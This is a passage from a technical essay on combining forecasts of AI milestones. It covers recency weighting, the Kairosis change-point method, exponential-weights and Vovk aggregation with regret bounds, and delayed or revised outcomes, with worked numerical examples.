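An analyst who can't extrapolate a forecaster's revisions must still decide how much weight to give the old forecasts. For A and B, this decision changes the combined forecast more than the choice of pooling rule does. Averaging their January 2026 forecasts gives 0.60 and pooling them in log-odds gives 0.66, but averaging all six forecasts gives 0.37.

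### When the latest forecast is enough

Suppose several people forecast a milestone one after another, and each knows everything the earlier ones knew. If they all start from the same prior and update by Bayes' rule, the latest forecast is the best possible aggregate.

Let x be the latest forecast, and let q be the probability of the milestone given everyone's combined evidence. The latest forecaster already has all of that evidence, so x = q. An aggregator that returns x therefore has a regret of E[(x − q)²] = 0.

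The analyst does not need to know the prior or the information structure. When Arieli and colleagues studied nested information, no rule could guarantee a regret below 0.0225, because the aggregator did not know which expert was better informed. Here the analyst can tell from the dates which forecast is better informed.

Giving any weight to an older forecast makes the aggregate worse. If the analyst gives weight w to an older forecast y and 1 − w to the latest forecast x, the aggregate misses q by w(x − y), so the regret is w²E[(x − y)²]. The regret grows with how much the forecasters learned between the two forecasts. If forecaster A has forgotten nothing and nobody else has any evidence, averaging her 0.50 from 2025 with her 0.90 from 2026 gives 0.70, which is 0.20 too low.

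In practice, the argument can fail in several ways, one of which is that forecasters forget evidence. Suppose a forecaster sees one toss of the coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It comes up heads, and she puts the chance of heads at 2/3. A year later she has forgotten that toss, sees another come up heads, and says 2/3 again. The right answer after both tosses is 3/4, but only someone who kept the first forecast could work that out.

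Another problem is carelessness. Suppose each report equals the forecaster's belief plus an independent error with variance s², and let M be the expected squared change in her belief between two rounds. If the analyst gives weight w to the older report, the expected squared distance from the forecaster's current belief is

w²(M + s²) + (1 − w)²s²,

which is smallest at w = s²/(M + 2s²). With an error of 0.10 (so s² = 0.01) and a typical change in belief of 0.10, the older report should get a third of the weight. If her belief typically changes by 0.40, as A's forecast did in the last year, the older report should get about 6%. Averaging over rounds is therefore a reasonable way to reduce noise when little has happened and a poor one when a lot has.

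The latest forecast may also come from someone who doesn't know what the earlier forecasters knew. A respondent to AI Impacts' December 2024 round has no access to what a different respondent noticed in 2023. Publishing the earlier forecasts only partly helps. In the example with the chips and the software, the software expert learns nothing from her colleague's forecast of 0.5. If the forecasters have different priors, the later one may have all the evidence and still give a probability that the earlier one would reject given the same evidence.

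If A and B both remember everything and reason perfectly, each one's latest forecast makes their own earlier ones redundant, as long as the analyst considers each expert separately. But each knows things the other doesn't, and combining their latest forecasts requires a prior. Their earlier forecasts may contain information about that prior.

### Old forecasts as evidence of the starting point

The average-prior rule uses the mean of the current forecasts, 0.60, as the prior, which gives an aggregate of 0.72 for A and B. A prior of 0.60 is an odd guess for two people who forecast 0.20 and 0.10 two years earlier.

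If A and B had started from a common prior in January 2024 and received conditionally independent signals only after that, their opening forecasts would both have equaled the prior. The forecasts differ, so the assumption is not quite true, but the analyst might attribute the difference to carelessness and use the mean, 0.15, as the prior. The prior odds are then 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.176. Dividing the product of A's and B's odds by the prior odds gives combined odds of 9 × 0.43/0.176 ≈ 21.9, which raises the aggregate from 0.72 to 0.96.

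Taking the prior from an earlier round of forecasts is an inference from the theory. Arieli and colleagues give the formula for a known prior, but their aggregator receives only one forecast from each expert, and they don't propose getting the prior this way.

Averaging the old forecasts with the new ones lowers the aggregate, because the old forecasts are low. Using them as the prior instead raises it, because a lower starting point implies that A and B have found more evidence since. With a prior of 0.15, A's evidence has multiplied the odds by 51 and B's by 2.4, and the formula applies both factors in full.

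Counting both in full is right only if they found separate evidence. If both read about the same new AI model in 2025, the formula counts that news twice. The correct divisor is the odds given everything that A and B both know, which includes any news they share. The aggregate then depends on how far the shared news alone would have moved them, assuming that the rest of their evidence is conditionally independent:

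| Probability given only what both know | Aggregate of 0.90 and 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 0.15 (no shared news since 2024) | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 (the average-prior rule's guess) | 0.72 |

In the second row, B's forecast is based entirely on news she shares with A, so A's forecast already reflects all the evidence and the aggregate is 0.90.

Most evidence about AI progress is public, and much of it since 2024 has presumably moved A and B in the same direction, so 0.96 is probably too high. The opening forecasts cast some doubt on the average-prior rule's 0.72. For 0.72 to be right, the shared news must have raised the probability from about 0.15 to 0.60, and B must then have found private evidence that lowered her forecast to 0.30. That could have happened, but the record contains no evidence of it.

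The method is unsuitable for a large panel, where a small error in the prior can reverse the answer, as the example of ten experts who all say 0.30 showed. Opening forecasts can't determine the prior precisely enough to prevent this.

### Rules that favour recent forecasts

Most working aggregators pool forecasts and give recent ones more weight, rather than trying to infer a prior. One method, a window, keeps only the newest forecasts. Another, exponential decay, halves a forecast's weight at a fixed interval, called the half-life.

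In the example, A and B average 0.15 in January 2024, 0.35 in January 2025 and 0.60 in January 2026. With a half-life of one year, the three rounds get weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so the aggregate is

(0.25 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.60)/1.75 ≈ 0.46.

| Weighting | Aggregate |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.37 |
| Half-life of four years | 0.39 |
| Half-life of one year | 0.46 |
| Half-life of six months | 0.53 |
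| Latest forecasts only | 0.60 |

Because the forecasts rose every year, giving the old ones any weight lowers the combined forecast. Choosing a half-life therefore requires a judgement about how quickly evidence about AI goes out of date, which the forecasts themselves don't provide.

Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, describe the trade-off behind these rules. Forecasts tend to improve as an event approaches, which favours a short window, but a short window leaves fewer people to average over. They used data from a geopolitical forecasting competition, with horizons of weeks or months, and from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, where some horizons are several years. One of their suggestions is to keep the newest 20% of forecasts, which requires a crowd. Here, a fifth of six forecasts is about one, and A and B gave their newest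 forecasts in the same month, so the aggregate would be 0.90 or 0.30 depending on which of them answered later.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system that pooled forecasts from people and statistical models on 398 questions between April and November 2019. SAGE combined a window with decay by keeping the newest 40% of the human forecasts on each question and applying exponential decay within that 40%. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, SAGE's best official method scored 0.307, against 0.340 for the best method in a control group without the statistical models.

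SAGE also weighted people by their past accuracy and adjusted for overconfidence, so that result can't be credited to the recency rule. When Benjamin and colleagues applied SAGE's method for pooling human forecasts to the control group's forecasts, the method accounted for only about 31% of the difference. They attribute its advantage mainly to less extremizing.

Metaculus publishes a recency-weighted median of its users' forecasts. According to a forum user who analysed about 850 resolved questions, the weights are proportional to e^√n, where n is a forecaster's rank from the oldest current forecast (n = 1) to the newest. With 100 forecasters, someone about 13 places behind the newest gets half the newest forecaster's weight, and the newest 20 people have about 69% of the total. In that analysis, recency weighting scored better than equal weights.

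This scheme counts each person once, using their current forecast. That is a sensible starting point for a panel that answers every round, because it discards the forecasts people have replaced. The remaining question is how much to discount forecasts from people who haven't updated for a while.

### Kairosis

Windows and decay discount old forecasts at the same rate whether or not anything has happened since. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2025), in *Kairosis*, propose discounting them according to the evidence that the crowd's opinion has changed. Their method looks for the most recent change point, a moment at which the distribution of forecasts shifted, and gives less weight to forecasts made before it. It works as follows:

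1. Put all R forecasts in order of time. The method measures time in forecasts, not days, so a busy week counts for more than a quiet month.
2. Before looking at the values, assume a fixed chance p of a change between one forecast and the next. The prior probability that the last change came at forecast r is then p(1 − p)^(R − r). Hassoun and colleagues set p to 1/10.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bins. For each possible change point, count how many forecasts fall in each bin before it and how many after it.
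4. Calculate how probable these counts are if the forecasts before and after came from two unrelated distributions. The formula gives a high probability when the forecasts on each side are concentrated in a few bins.
5. Multiply this by the prior probability from step 2, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. This gives the probability that each candidate was the last change point.
6. Weight each forecast by the probability that the last change came before it, and take the weighted median of the original forecasts.

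The formula in step 4 is the Dirichlet-categorical distribution. If a side has n₁, …, n₅ forecasts in the five bins, N in total, its probability is

[Γ(Σαₖ)/Γ(N + Σαₖ)] × Π Γ(nₖ + αₖ)/Γ(αₖ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The α's act as imaginary forecasts added to each bin beforehand. After the change, each bin gets one. Before it, each bin gets 0.2 for every earlier forecast, which makes the method more tolerant of a varied history, since the older forecasts may span several earlier changes.

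Hassoun and colleagues work through a simulated example with possible change points at 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through the record. The prior probability of a change at 80% is about three times that of a change at 50%, because it is more recent. But the forecasts are about 78 times as probable if the change came at 50% than if it came at 80%, because splitting the record at 50% leaves the forecasts on each side fairly concentrated. The resulting probabilities are 0.005 for a change at 20%, 0.959 for 50% and 0.037 for 80%. Forecasts from the last fifth of the record therefore get a weight of 1, those between 50% and 80% get 0.963, and those between 20% and 50% get 0.005.

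On the real question of whether Donald Trump would be US president in 2019, the method found a probable change in early August 2017. It weighted later forecasts between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones below 0.25. The change coincided with news about documents in the investigation of Russian interference, though Hassoun and colleagues say they can't establish a connection.

They tested the method on 650 Metaculus questions, which were open for 145 days and attracted 893 forecasts on average. For each question they scored the aggregate at an early, a middle and a late date. These are the results for weighted medians:

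| Weighting | Mean Brier score | Skill, from Brier scores | Skill, from logarithmic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.060 | 0.046 |
| Newest 20% | 0.143 | −0.135 | −0.011 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | −0.211 | −0.040 |

Skill is the proportion by which a method's loss on a question is lower than that of the equally weighted median, averaged over questions. Kairosis was the only one of these weightings to beat equal weights, but its mean Brier score was just 0.006 better. Individual forecasts averaged 0.179, so nearly all of the improvement over a typical forecaster came from taking a median rather than from weighting it.

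The skill scores make the simple recency rules look worse than they were. The newest 20% had the same mean Brier score as equal weights, to three decimals, but a skill score of −0.135. Because skill is a ratio, it is very sensitive to questions on which the benchmark was nearly perfect. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.02 scores 0.0004 and a forecast of 0.04 scores 0.0016. The second forecast has a skill of −3 relative to the first, even though the difference between their scores is negligible.

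The comparison also understates how well exponential decay can do. Hassoun and colleagues used the same rate as in the Kairosis prior, so each forecast got 90% of the weight of the next newer one. The newest ten forecasts therefore had about 65% of the total weight, even when there were hundreds of forecasts. A very slow decay is almost the same as equal weights, which scored 0.143, so some slower rate must have done about that well or better. The test shows that this rate was too fast for these crowds, but it provides little evidence about decay in general.

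This result may seem to conflict with the forum user's finding that recency weighting helps on Metaculus, but the two analyses used different weights and different data. The forum user's data had one current forecast per person, whereas Hassoun and colleagues couldn't identify individuals and pooled every forecast made on a question, including those that people had since replaced.

Forecasts of AI milestones are often about dates or quantities, so Kairosis's results on more than 200 questions with numerical answers are also relevant. It again scored better than equal weights, with a skill of 0.042. But that is only about one and a half times the reported standard deviation of 0.027, so the advantage could be due to chance.

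### What Kairosis assumes

Hassoun and colleagues use a statistical model of the forecasts, with a constant chance of change, a choice of bins, and forecasts that are interchangeable on each side of a change. They write that the method makes no assumptions about the distribution of forecasts, which is true in the sense that it doesn't assume a bell curve or any other particular shape. It also doesn't model the experts' evidence or the process that generates outcomes. They report that the scores hardly depend on the settings as long as p is below 0.2 and the number set to 0.2 in the α's stays above 0.1.

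A more serious problem for AI surveys is that Kairosis doesn't distinguish between experts changing their minds and a change in who responds. If a survey adds a conference whose members expect AI sooner, the distribution of forecasts shifts and Kairosis discounts the earlier rounds, even though nobody has learned anything. An analyst would have to hold the mix of groups fixed before applying the method.

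The method also needs many forecasts. The six forecasts from A and B are only 1.2 to 2.3 times as probable if the change came after the January 2025 round as if it came after the January 2024 round. The exact ratio depends on which bin includes 0.20. With so little evidence, the prior from step 2 largely determines the weights.

A detected change is evidence that opinion moved, but not that it moved in the right direction. Hassoun and colleagues show four questions on which Kairosis accurately tracked the crowd's forecasts, but the crowd was wrong. They suggest that people may have overreacted, or responded to news that contained little information.

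### After a major model release

A fixed window, such as the newest 20% of forecasts, works poorly after a laboratory releases an AI model that performs much better than expected. The window will include outdated forecasts if few panelists have forecast since the release, and exclude up-to-date ones if many have. Starting the window at the release makes more sense, but may leave only a handful of forecasts.

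A simple calculation shows when the older forecasts are still worth including. Suppose there are n forecasts from before the release and m from after it. Within each group, forecasts scatter independently around a centre with standard deviation s, and the release moved the centre by b. The analyst wants to estimate the new centre. If she gives weight w to the old group's mean and 1 − w to the new group's mean, her expected squared error is

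w²(b² + s²/n) + (1 − w)²s²/m,

which is smallest at

w = (s²/m) ÷ (b² + s²/n + s²/m).

On the Metaculus questions that Hassoun and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the forecasts on a question was about 0.18 on average. With that figure and 50 old forecasts, the old group should get these weights:

| Shift caused by the release | 5 new forecasts | 50 new forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
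| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

With 50 new forecasts, even a modest shift leaves the old ones with almost no weight. The mean of only five new forecasts is noisy, so the old group should still get more than a third of the weight after a shift of 0.10. As a rule of thumb, the old group's weight falls below 10% once the shift exceeds 3s/√m, or about 0.24 for five new forecasts and 0.08 for 50.

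The shift is hard to estimate. The best method is to ask a random part of the panel again soon after the release. Failing that, it is better to compare the forecasts of people who answered both before and after than to compare the two groups' means, since the people who update quickly after a release may be the ones it impressed most, or may have had higher forecasts all along. Even a random sample can mislead if it is small. In a sample of five, one person who raises her forecast by 0.50 shifts the average by 0.10, even if the others don't change theirs.

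The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If everybody overreacts to the release in the same way, asking more people doesn't help, and the old forecasts should get more weight than the table shows.

A model release makes old forecasts outdated only to the extent that it was a surprise. Forecasters who expected a model of that quality by that date have already allowed for it and, if they are coherent, won't change their forecasts much. The shift in forecasts can also differ between milestones. A model that is unexpectedly good at programming may make last year's forecasts about software obsolete but leave those about household robots almost as good as before, so the analyst should estimate the shift and choose the window separately for each milestone.

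She should also choose the procedure before seeing the aggregates. In the example, the aggregate is 0.46 with a one-year half-life and 0.60 with the latest forecasts alone. Someone who tries several weightings can easily find a reason to prefer the one that gives the number she expected.

All of this requires the date of each answer, not just the date of the round. For example, an analyst who had those dates for the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey could compare the answers given before METR's benchmark update of 8 May with those given after it.

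## Learning weights as milestones resolve

A and B have no track record on AI milestones, so every method so far has treated them as equally skilled. Few AI milestones have resolved, but questions about next year's AI models resolve often, and an analyst can give more weight to the forecasters who did better on them. The theory of how to do this is called prediction with expert advice.

### Weights that shrink with losses

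For each question, the analyst goes through the same four steps:

1. Every expert gives a probability.
2. The analyst combines the probabilities, using the current weights.
3. The outcome becomes known, and the analyst calculates each expert's loss.
4. She multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss).

The number η is the learning rate. If N experts each start with a weight of 1/N, an expert with total loss L has a weight proportional to e^(−ηL). This is why the method is called exponential weights; it is also known as Hedge. With η = 2, an expert whose total loss is higher than another's by 1 has about 14% of the other's weight.

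V'yugin and Trunov (2021), in *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, describe two ways to carry out step 2 when the loss is the Brier score. One is the weighted mean, with a learning rate of at most 1/2. The other is a substitution rule due to the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk, which allows a learning rate of up to 2. It starts by calculating a target loss for each outcome:

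g(0) = −(1/η) ln Σ wᵢ e^(−ηpᵢ²)

g(1) = −(1/η) ln Σ wᵢ e^(−η(1 − pᵢ)²)

Here pᵢ is expert i's forecast, and wᵢ is her share of the total weight. The first target applies if the event doesn't happen, and the second if it does. Each is a kind of average of the experts' losses in which the smaller losses count for more. The aggregate is then

1/2 + (g(0) − g(1))/2,

and its loss is never above the target, whichever outcome occurs.

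### A worked case

Two invented forecasters, C and D, have answered three short-term questions about AI:

| Outcome | C's forecast | C's loss | D's forecast | D's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.49 | | 1.14 |

On a fourth question, C forecasts 0.7 and D forecasts 0.2.

For the weighted mean with η = 1/2, C's weight is proportional to e^(−0.245) = 0.783 and D's to e^(−0.57) = 0.566. Their shares are 0.58 and 0.42, so the aggregate is 0.58 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.49.

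For Vovk's rule with η = 2, the weights are proportional to e^(−0.98) = 0.375 and e^(−2.28) = 0.102, which gives shares of 0.786 and 0.214. The target losses are

g(0) = −½ ln(0.786 × e^(−0.98) + 0.214 × e^(−0.08)) = −½ ln 0.493 = 0.354

g(1) = −½ ln(0.786 × e^(−0.18) + 0.214 × e^(−1.28)) = −½ ln 0.716 = 0.167

and the aggregate is 0.5 + (0.354 − 0.167)/2 = 0.59. Its loss would be 0.352 after a "no" and 0.165 after a "yes", just under the two targets.

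Almost all of the difference between 0.49 and 0.59 comes from the learning rate. With shares of 0.786 and 0.214, an ordinary weighted mean also rounds to 0.59. The substitution formula matters when experts disagree more sharply. If an expert with a share of 0.9 forecasts 1 and another with a share of 0.1 forecasts 0, the weighted mean is 0.90 and Vovk's rule gives 0.85. If the outcome is "no", the mean's loss is 0.81, above the target of 0.75.

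The calculation is even simpler with the logarithmic score. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives 1 as the highest learning rate at which the weighted mean keeps its guarantee for that score. At this rate, the analyst multiplies each expert's weight by the probability the expert gave to what happened. C's weight is proportional to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224 and D's to 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054, so the aggregate is 0.60. Bayes' rule gives the same number if we assume that either C or D knew the true probabilities and that each was equally likely to be the one who did, but the guarantee holds without that assumption.

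### Why the outcomes can be arbitrary

Let W be the total weight before the analyst rescales anything, so W starts at 1. Each question multiplies W by the average of e^(−η × loss) over the experts, weighted by their shares. Both rules choose an aggregate whose loss h satisfies

e^(−ηh) ≥ the weighted average of e^(−η × loss).

For the weighted mean, this holds because e^(−η(p − y)²) is a concave function of the forecast p when η is at most 1/2, and the value of a concave function at an average is at least the average of its values. It holds for Vovk's rule because the target g is defined so that the average equals e^(−ηg), and the aggregate's loss is at most g.

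After T questions, W is therefore at most e^(−ηH), where H is the aggregate's total loss. But W includes the weight of every expert, and an expert with total loss L still has a weight of (1/N)e^(−ηL). So

(1/N)e^(−ηL) ≤ e^(−ηH), which means H ≤ L + (ln N)/η.

This holds for every expert, including the best one, so the cumulative regret is at most (ln N)/η. This bound is 2 ln N for the weighted mean with η = 1/2, and (ln N)/2 for Vovk's rule with η = 2.

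The proof holds however the outcomes arise. They may be independent, all follow from one event, or be chosen by an adversary who has seen the aggregate and wants to make it look bad. The experts may also be incompetent or conspire against the analyst, but the guarantee is only relative to the best of them.

On the three questions above, Vovk's rule would have forecast 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55, for a total loss of 0.71. C's total is 0.49, so the regret is 0.22, which is within the bound of (ln 2)/2 = 0.35. But the simple mean of C and D would have had a smaller loss, 0.62. The weights moved towards C just before the question on which D did much better, which can easily happen on a short record.

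Many other losses don't allow such a small bound. *MetaCURL* (2024) restates the standard result for any loss that lies between 0 and 1 and is convex in the forecast. With the weighted mean, the regret is at most (ln N)/η + Tη/8. A learning rate η of √(8 ln N / T) minimizes this bound, giving √(T ln N / 2). If the analyst doesn't know T in advance, she can instead set the rate to √(4 ln N / t) for question t. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N) for that choice.

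### What the bounds are worth

One real record of AI forecasts, which a later section covers, has 169 forecasters and 38 resolved questions. For a record of that size, the bounds are as follows:

| Rule | Bound on total regret | Value | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, any convex loss from 0 to 1 | √(T ln N / 2) | 9.87 | 0.26 |
| Weighted mean, Brier score | 2 ln N | 10.26 | 0.27 |
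| Vovk's rule, Brier score | (ln N)/2 | 2.56 | 0.07 |

The first two bounds are useless here, because always answering 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question and so keeps regret to at most 0.25 per question, even against a perfect expert. Vovk's bound of 0.07 is lower than that, but it is still a large margin in forecasting. On the Metaculus questions in the previous section, the best weighting improved the mean Brier score by 0.006.

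*Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller constant for series of every length. (The paper adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score, so its bound is ln N with a learning rate of 1.) It also tests the rule on bookmakers' odds for 6,473 football matches and 10,087 tennis matches. The rule's total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker, even though some bookmakers did badly. For the tennis data, the bound was fairly tight.

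Those records are hundreds of times longer than the AI record. Vovk's total bound doesn't grow with the number of questions, so the bound per question shrinks as a series gets longer. An analyst needs 257 questions to bring it down to 0.01 per question with 169 forecasters, but only 35 with two. She can't easily get more resolved questions, but she can reduce the number of experts. For example, if she sorts the forecasters into five groups in advance and treats each group's median as one expert, the bound over 38 questions falls from 0.07 to 0.02 per question. The comparison is then with the best group median, which may do worse than the best individual.

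The starting weights don't have to be equal. If an expert starts with weight w, the same proof gives a bound of ln(1/w)/η against that expert. An analyst can add the simple mean of all the forecasts as an extra expert and give it half of the starting weight. With Vovk's rule, the aggregate can then lose at most 0.35 more than the simple mean over the 38 questions, or 0.009 per question. The 169 forecasters share the other half of the weight, so the bound against the best of them rises only from 2.56 to 2.91.

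This protection is worth having because the simple mean is hard to beat. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, note that weights based on past errors can be unstable when the record is short. Their own method, designed for forecasts of quantities, chooses the weights that minimize

Σ wᵢ²(μᵢ − m)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

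in its simplest version. Here μᵢ is an expert's current forecast, m is the centre of the crowd, sᵢ is the weight that her record alone would justify, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The method did better than its competitors on Walmart sales and on macroeconomic forecasts, including a panel whose members came and went. For AI milestones, it has the drawback that an expert far from the crowd loses weight even if she is far from it because she knows more. Su and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and rely on the track record to limit it. They also derive the first term by treating the experts' forecasts as independent draws from one distribution, whereas exponential weights need no such assumption.

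### Scoring whole curves

A forecaster who gives a full cumulative curve for a milestone makes a forecast for every date. V'yugin and Trunov's analysis shows why counting each date as a separate question doesn't make the guarantee any stronger.

A curve F is scored with the continuous ranked probability score. If the milestone arrives at time y, this score is the integral of (F(u))² over dates u before y plus the integral of (1 − F(u))² over dates from y onwards. Dividing the score over a fixed period from a to b by b − a gives the average Brier score across the dates in that period.

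The aggregator applies Vovk's rule separately at each date, with the same expert weights throughout, and the result is always a valid cumulative curve. In units of average Brier score, the regret over the series is again at most (ln N)/2, so a milestone counts as one question however many dates the analyst scores. If the dates counted separately, an expert who expects a milestone ten years too early would be penalized again at every scored date in those ten years for the same mistake.

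### Late outcomes

So far we have assumed that each outcome is known before the next forecast is made. With AI questions, this year's forecasts are often due before last year's questions have resolved.

Suppose an analyst asks one question a month, and each outcome arrives twelve months after the forecast. She could keep thirteen separate sets of weights and use them in turn. The set she used in January 2026 is next needed in February 2027, after its first question has resolved, so each set is used on a series without delays. With 169 forecasters, Vovk's bound is 2.56 for each set and about 33 for all thirteen. To get the bound down to 0.07 per question, she needs 494 questions instead of 38, which would take about 41 years.

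*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) traces this argument to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002). When every outcome arrives d questions late, the best possible worst-case regret is about √(d + 1) times as large in problems where it would otherwise grow as √T, and about d + 1 times as large where it would grow as ln T. The worst case is a repeated surprise, such as an unexpected speed-up in AI progress that could make the same experts wrong about a dozen monthly questions before the analyst sees the first outcome.

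In practice, she would keep one set of weights and update it whenever an outcome arrives. Vovk and Zhdanov tried this with simultaneous matches, leaving the weights unchanged until all of them had finished, and the results looked the same as before. But only a few of their thousands of matches were pending at once, whereas a year of pending questions may be most of an AI record.

When delays vary, a few very late outcomes do less harm than many moderately late ones. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026) study a broader problem in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, where the learner picks a point from a set and suffers a loss. For convex losses in general, their regret grows roughly as the square root of T plus the sum of all the delays. For losses with enough curvature, the effect of delay depends on the largest number of outcomes pending at once, not the longest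 delay. Ryabchenko and colleagues give an example in which the first outcome arrives at the end and all the others arrive immediately. The longest delay is as long as the series, but only one outcome is ever pending. Adding a question about 2045 to a monthly survey therefore barely slows the analyst's learning from the other questions.

Long delays also mean that the analyst weights experts by how they used to forecast. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, had this problem with forecasting programs that kept learning while their earlier forecasts awaited outcomes. By the time a forecast was scored, the version that made it no longer existed. They conclude that experts should change slowly compared with the delay. People who forecast AI milestones may not. If someone rebuilt her model of AI progress in 2026,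 her results on questions from 2024 are mostly evidence about the old model.

Kim and colleagues also found that delays make the starting weights more important. On one set of exchange-rate data, a combination that started with equal weights kept half its weight on a harmful expert until the first outcomes arrived. Its squared error ended up 5.8% higher than that of the forecast they were trying to improve. This extra error disappeared when they ran the same updates on earlier data before the test. An AI analyst could similarly set starting weights from a completed forecasting tournament. If those weights are misleading, the damage is still limited by a proven bound, which is (ln 1,000)/2 = 3.45 even for an expert who starts with a share of 1/1,000.

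### Experts who skip questions

If D hadn't answered the third question, the analyst would need to enter a loss for her. Entering zero would reward her for not answering. C lost 0.36 on that question, so with η = 2, D's weight relative to C's would double.

V'yugin and Trunov instead assign an absent expert the aggregate's loss. When D is absent, the aggregate is C's 0.6, so both get a loss of 0.36 and their relative weights stay the same. With more experts, an absent expert's share of the weight also stays about the same. The other experts' weights rise or fall relative to hers depending on whether they do better or worse than the aggregate.

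The guarantee now compares the aggregate with each expert only on the questions she answered, where the aggregate's total loss exceeds hers by at most (ln N)/η. For an expert who answered 5 of the 38 questions on a panel of 169, the bound is 0.51 per answered question, which is too large to be useful. An analyst can therefore include occasional forecasters without disturbing the others' weights, but has almost no guarantee of doing as well as an excellent forecaster who rarely takes part.

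The same method can handle experts who are only partly qualified. Each forecast comes with a confidence level c between 0 and 1, set before the outcome is known. The analyst multiplies the expert's weight by c when forming the aggregate. After the outcome is known, the analyst assigns the expert a loss equal to c times the expert's own loss plus (1 − c) times the aggregate's loss. V'yugin and Trunov tested this on electricity demand with 21 statistical models, most of them trained on a particular season or time of day. Confidence was 1 inside a model's speciality and fell gradually to 0 outside it. The aggregate did substantially better than the one model trained on all the data. On an AI panel, a roboticist might have a confidence of 1 on questions about household robots and 0.3 on questions about mathematics.

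### When the best expert changes

Forecasters who do best while AI progress is fast may do worst if it slows down. Exponential weights adjust slowly to such a change because they depend on all losses since the beginning. If D's loss exceeds C's by 0.5 on each of ten questions, with η = 2 her weight falls to about 1/22,000 of C's. She would then have to beat C by the same margin on ten more questions for their weights to be equal again.

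After each update, a remedy called Fixed Share, which Kim and colleagues trace to Herbster and Warmuth (1998), takes a fixed fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among all the experts. With α = 0.1 and two experts, neither expert's weight can fall below 0.05, so an expert who starts doing well recovers within a few questions.

The aggregate now has a more ambitious rival, namely the best sequence of experts that changes at most k times. The earlier proof still works if we treat every possible sequence as an expert in its own right. Its starting weight is at least 1/N for the first expert, times α/N for every change, times 1 − α for every question on which nothing changes. The regret is therefore at most

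(1/η)[ln N + k ln(N/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))].

With Vovk's rule, 38 questions and α = 1/37, allowing the best expert to change once raises the bound per question from 0.07 to 0.20 for 169 forecasters, and from 0.02 to 0.10 for five groups. Thirty-eight questions are too few for a strong guarantee when the best expert changes, although Fixed Share may still do well in practice. Qiu and colleagues cite work by Korotin and others in 2020 that extends both exponential weights and Fixed Share to outcomes that arrive late.

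### Revised outcomes

A reported outcome sometimes turns out to be wrong. For example, a laboratory might report that its AI model passed a test, and an evaluator might find months later that the answers were in the model's training data.

Suppose this happens with the second of the three questions, and its outcome changes from "yes" to "no". C's total loss rises from 0.49 to 0.89, and D's falls from 1.14 to 0.74. D now has the larger share, 0.57, and Vovk's rule gives 0.43 on the fourth question instead of 0.59. The weights depend only on total losses, so they are easy to correct as long as the analyst has kept every forecast. She can't correct the forecasts she published in the meantime, and the regret bound doesn't cover the effect of the wrong outcome on them.

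A harder problem arises when the experts have learned from the provisional outcomes. Kim and colleagues studied this with day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones. Demand figures come out twice, once within an hour and again up to three months later, and the two figures differ by an average of 0.6% in Hungary and 9.4% in Italy. Kim and colleagues used exponential weights to combine each original forecast with two corrected versions of it, because nobody outside the grid operators could retrain the originals.

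When Kim and colleagues both learned from the early figures and evaluated against them, the combination reduced the mean squared error in all seven zones. One of the corrections on its own doubled the error in Denmark, where the original forecast was already very good. When they learned from the early figures but evaluated against the final ones, the combination reduced the error in only four zones. The corrected forecasts had all picked up the same bias, so no weighted average of them could remove it. When they learned from the final figures instead, the combination again reduced the error in all seven zones, even with a thirty-day delay.

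These were daily forecasts by computer programs with years of data, so they differ greatly from an AI panel's forecasts. But if every forecaster on the panel has learned about AI progress from the laboratories' own announcements, and an independent evaluator will decide whether AI has reached the milestone, the forecasters may share a bias too, and reweighting them wouldn't remove it. The analyst should score the earlier questions by the same standard that will apply to the milestone, even if that means waiting longer for the outcomes.

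### Learning log-odds weights

The benchmark for the rules so far is the best single expert. A good combination can outperform every expert, so the best combination would be a better benchmark. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) uses that benchmark for log-odds pooling, which takes a weighted sum of the experts' log-odds, with weights that add up to 1. The best combination is the fixed set of weights with the best logarithmic score in hindsight.

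Here the outcomes and forecasts can't both be arbitrary. Suppose C and D have equal weights at the start of 38 questions. On the first, C gives a probability of e^(−38) to an event that happens, while D gives it 0.5. The log-odds pool gives it about e^(−19), for a loss of 19, against 0.69 for D. If D is then certain and right on every remaining question, D adds no further loss, so the aggregate can never make up the difference. An adversary can do this whichever weights the analyst chooses, by making the expert with the larger weight absurdly wrong.

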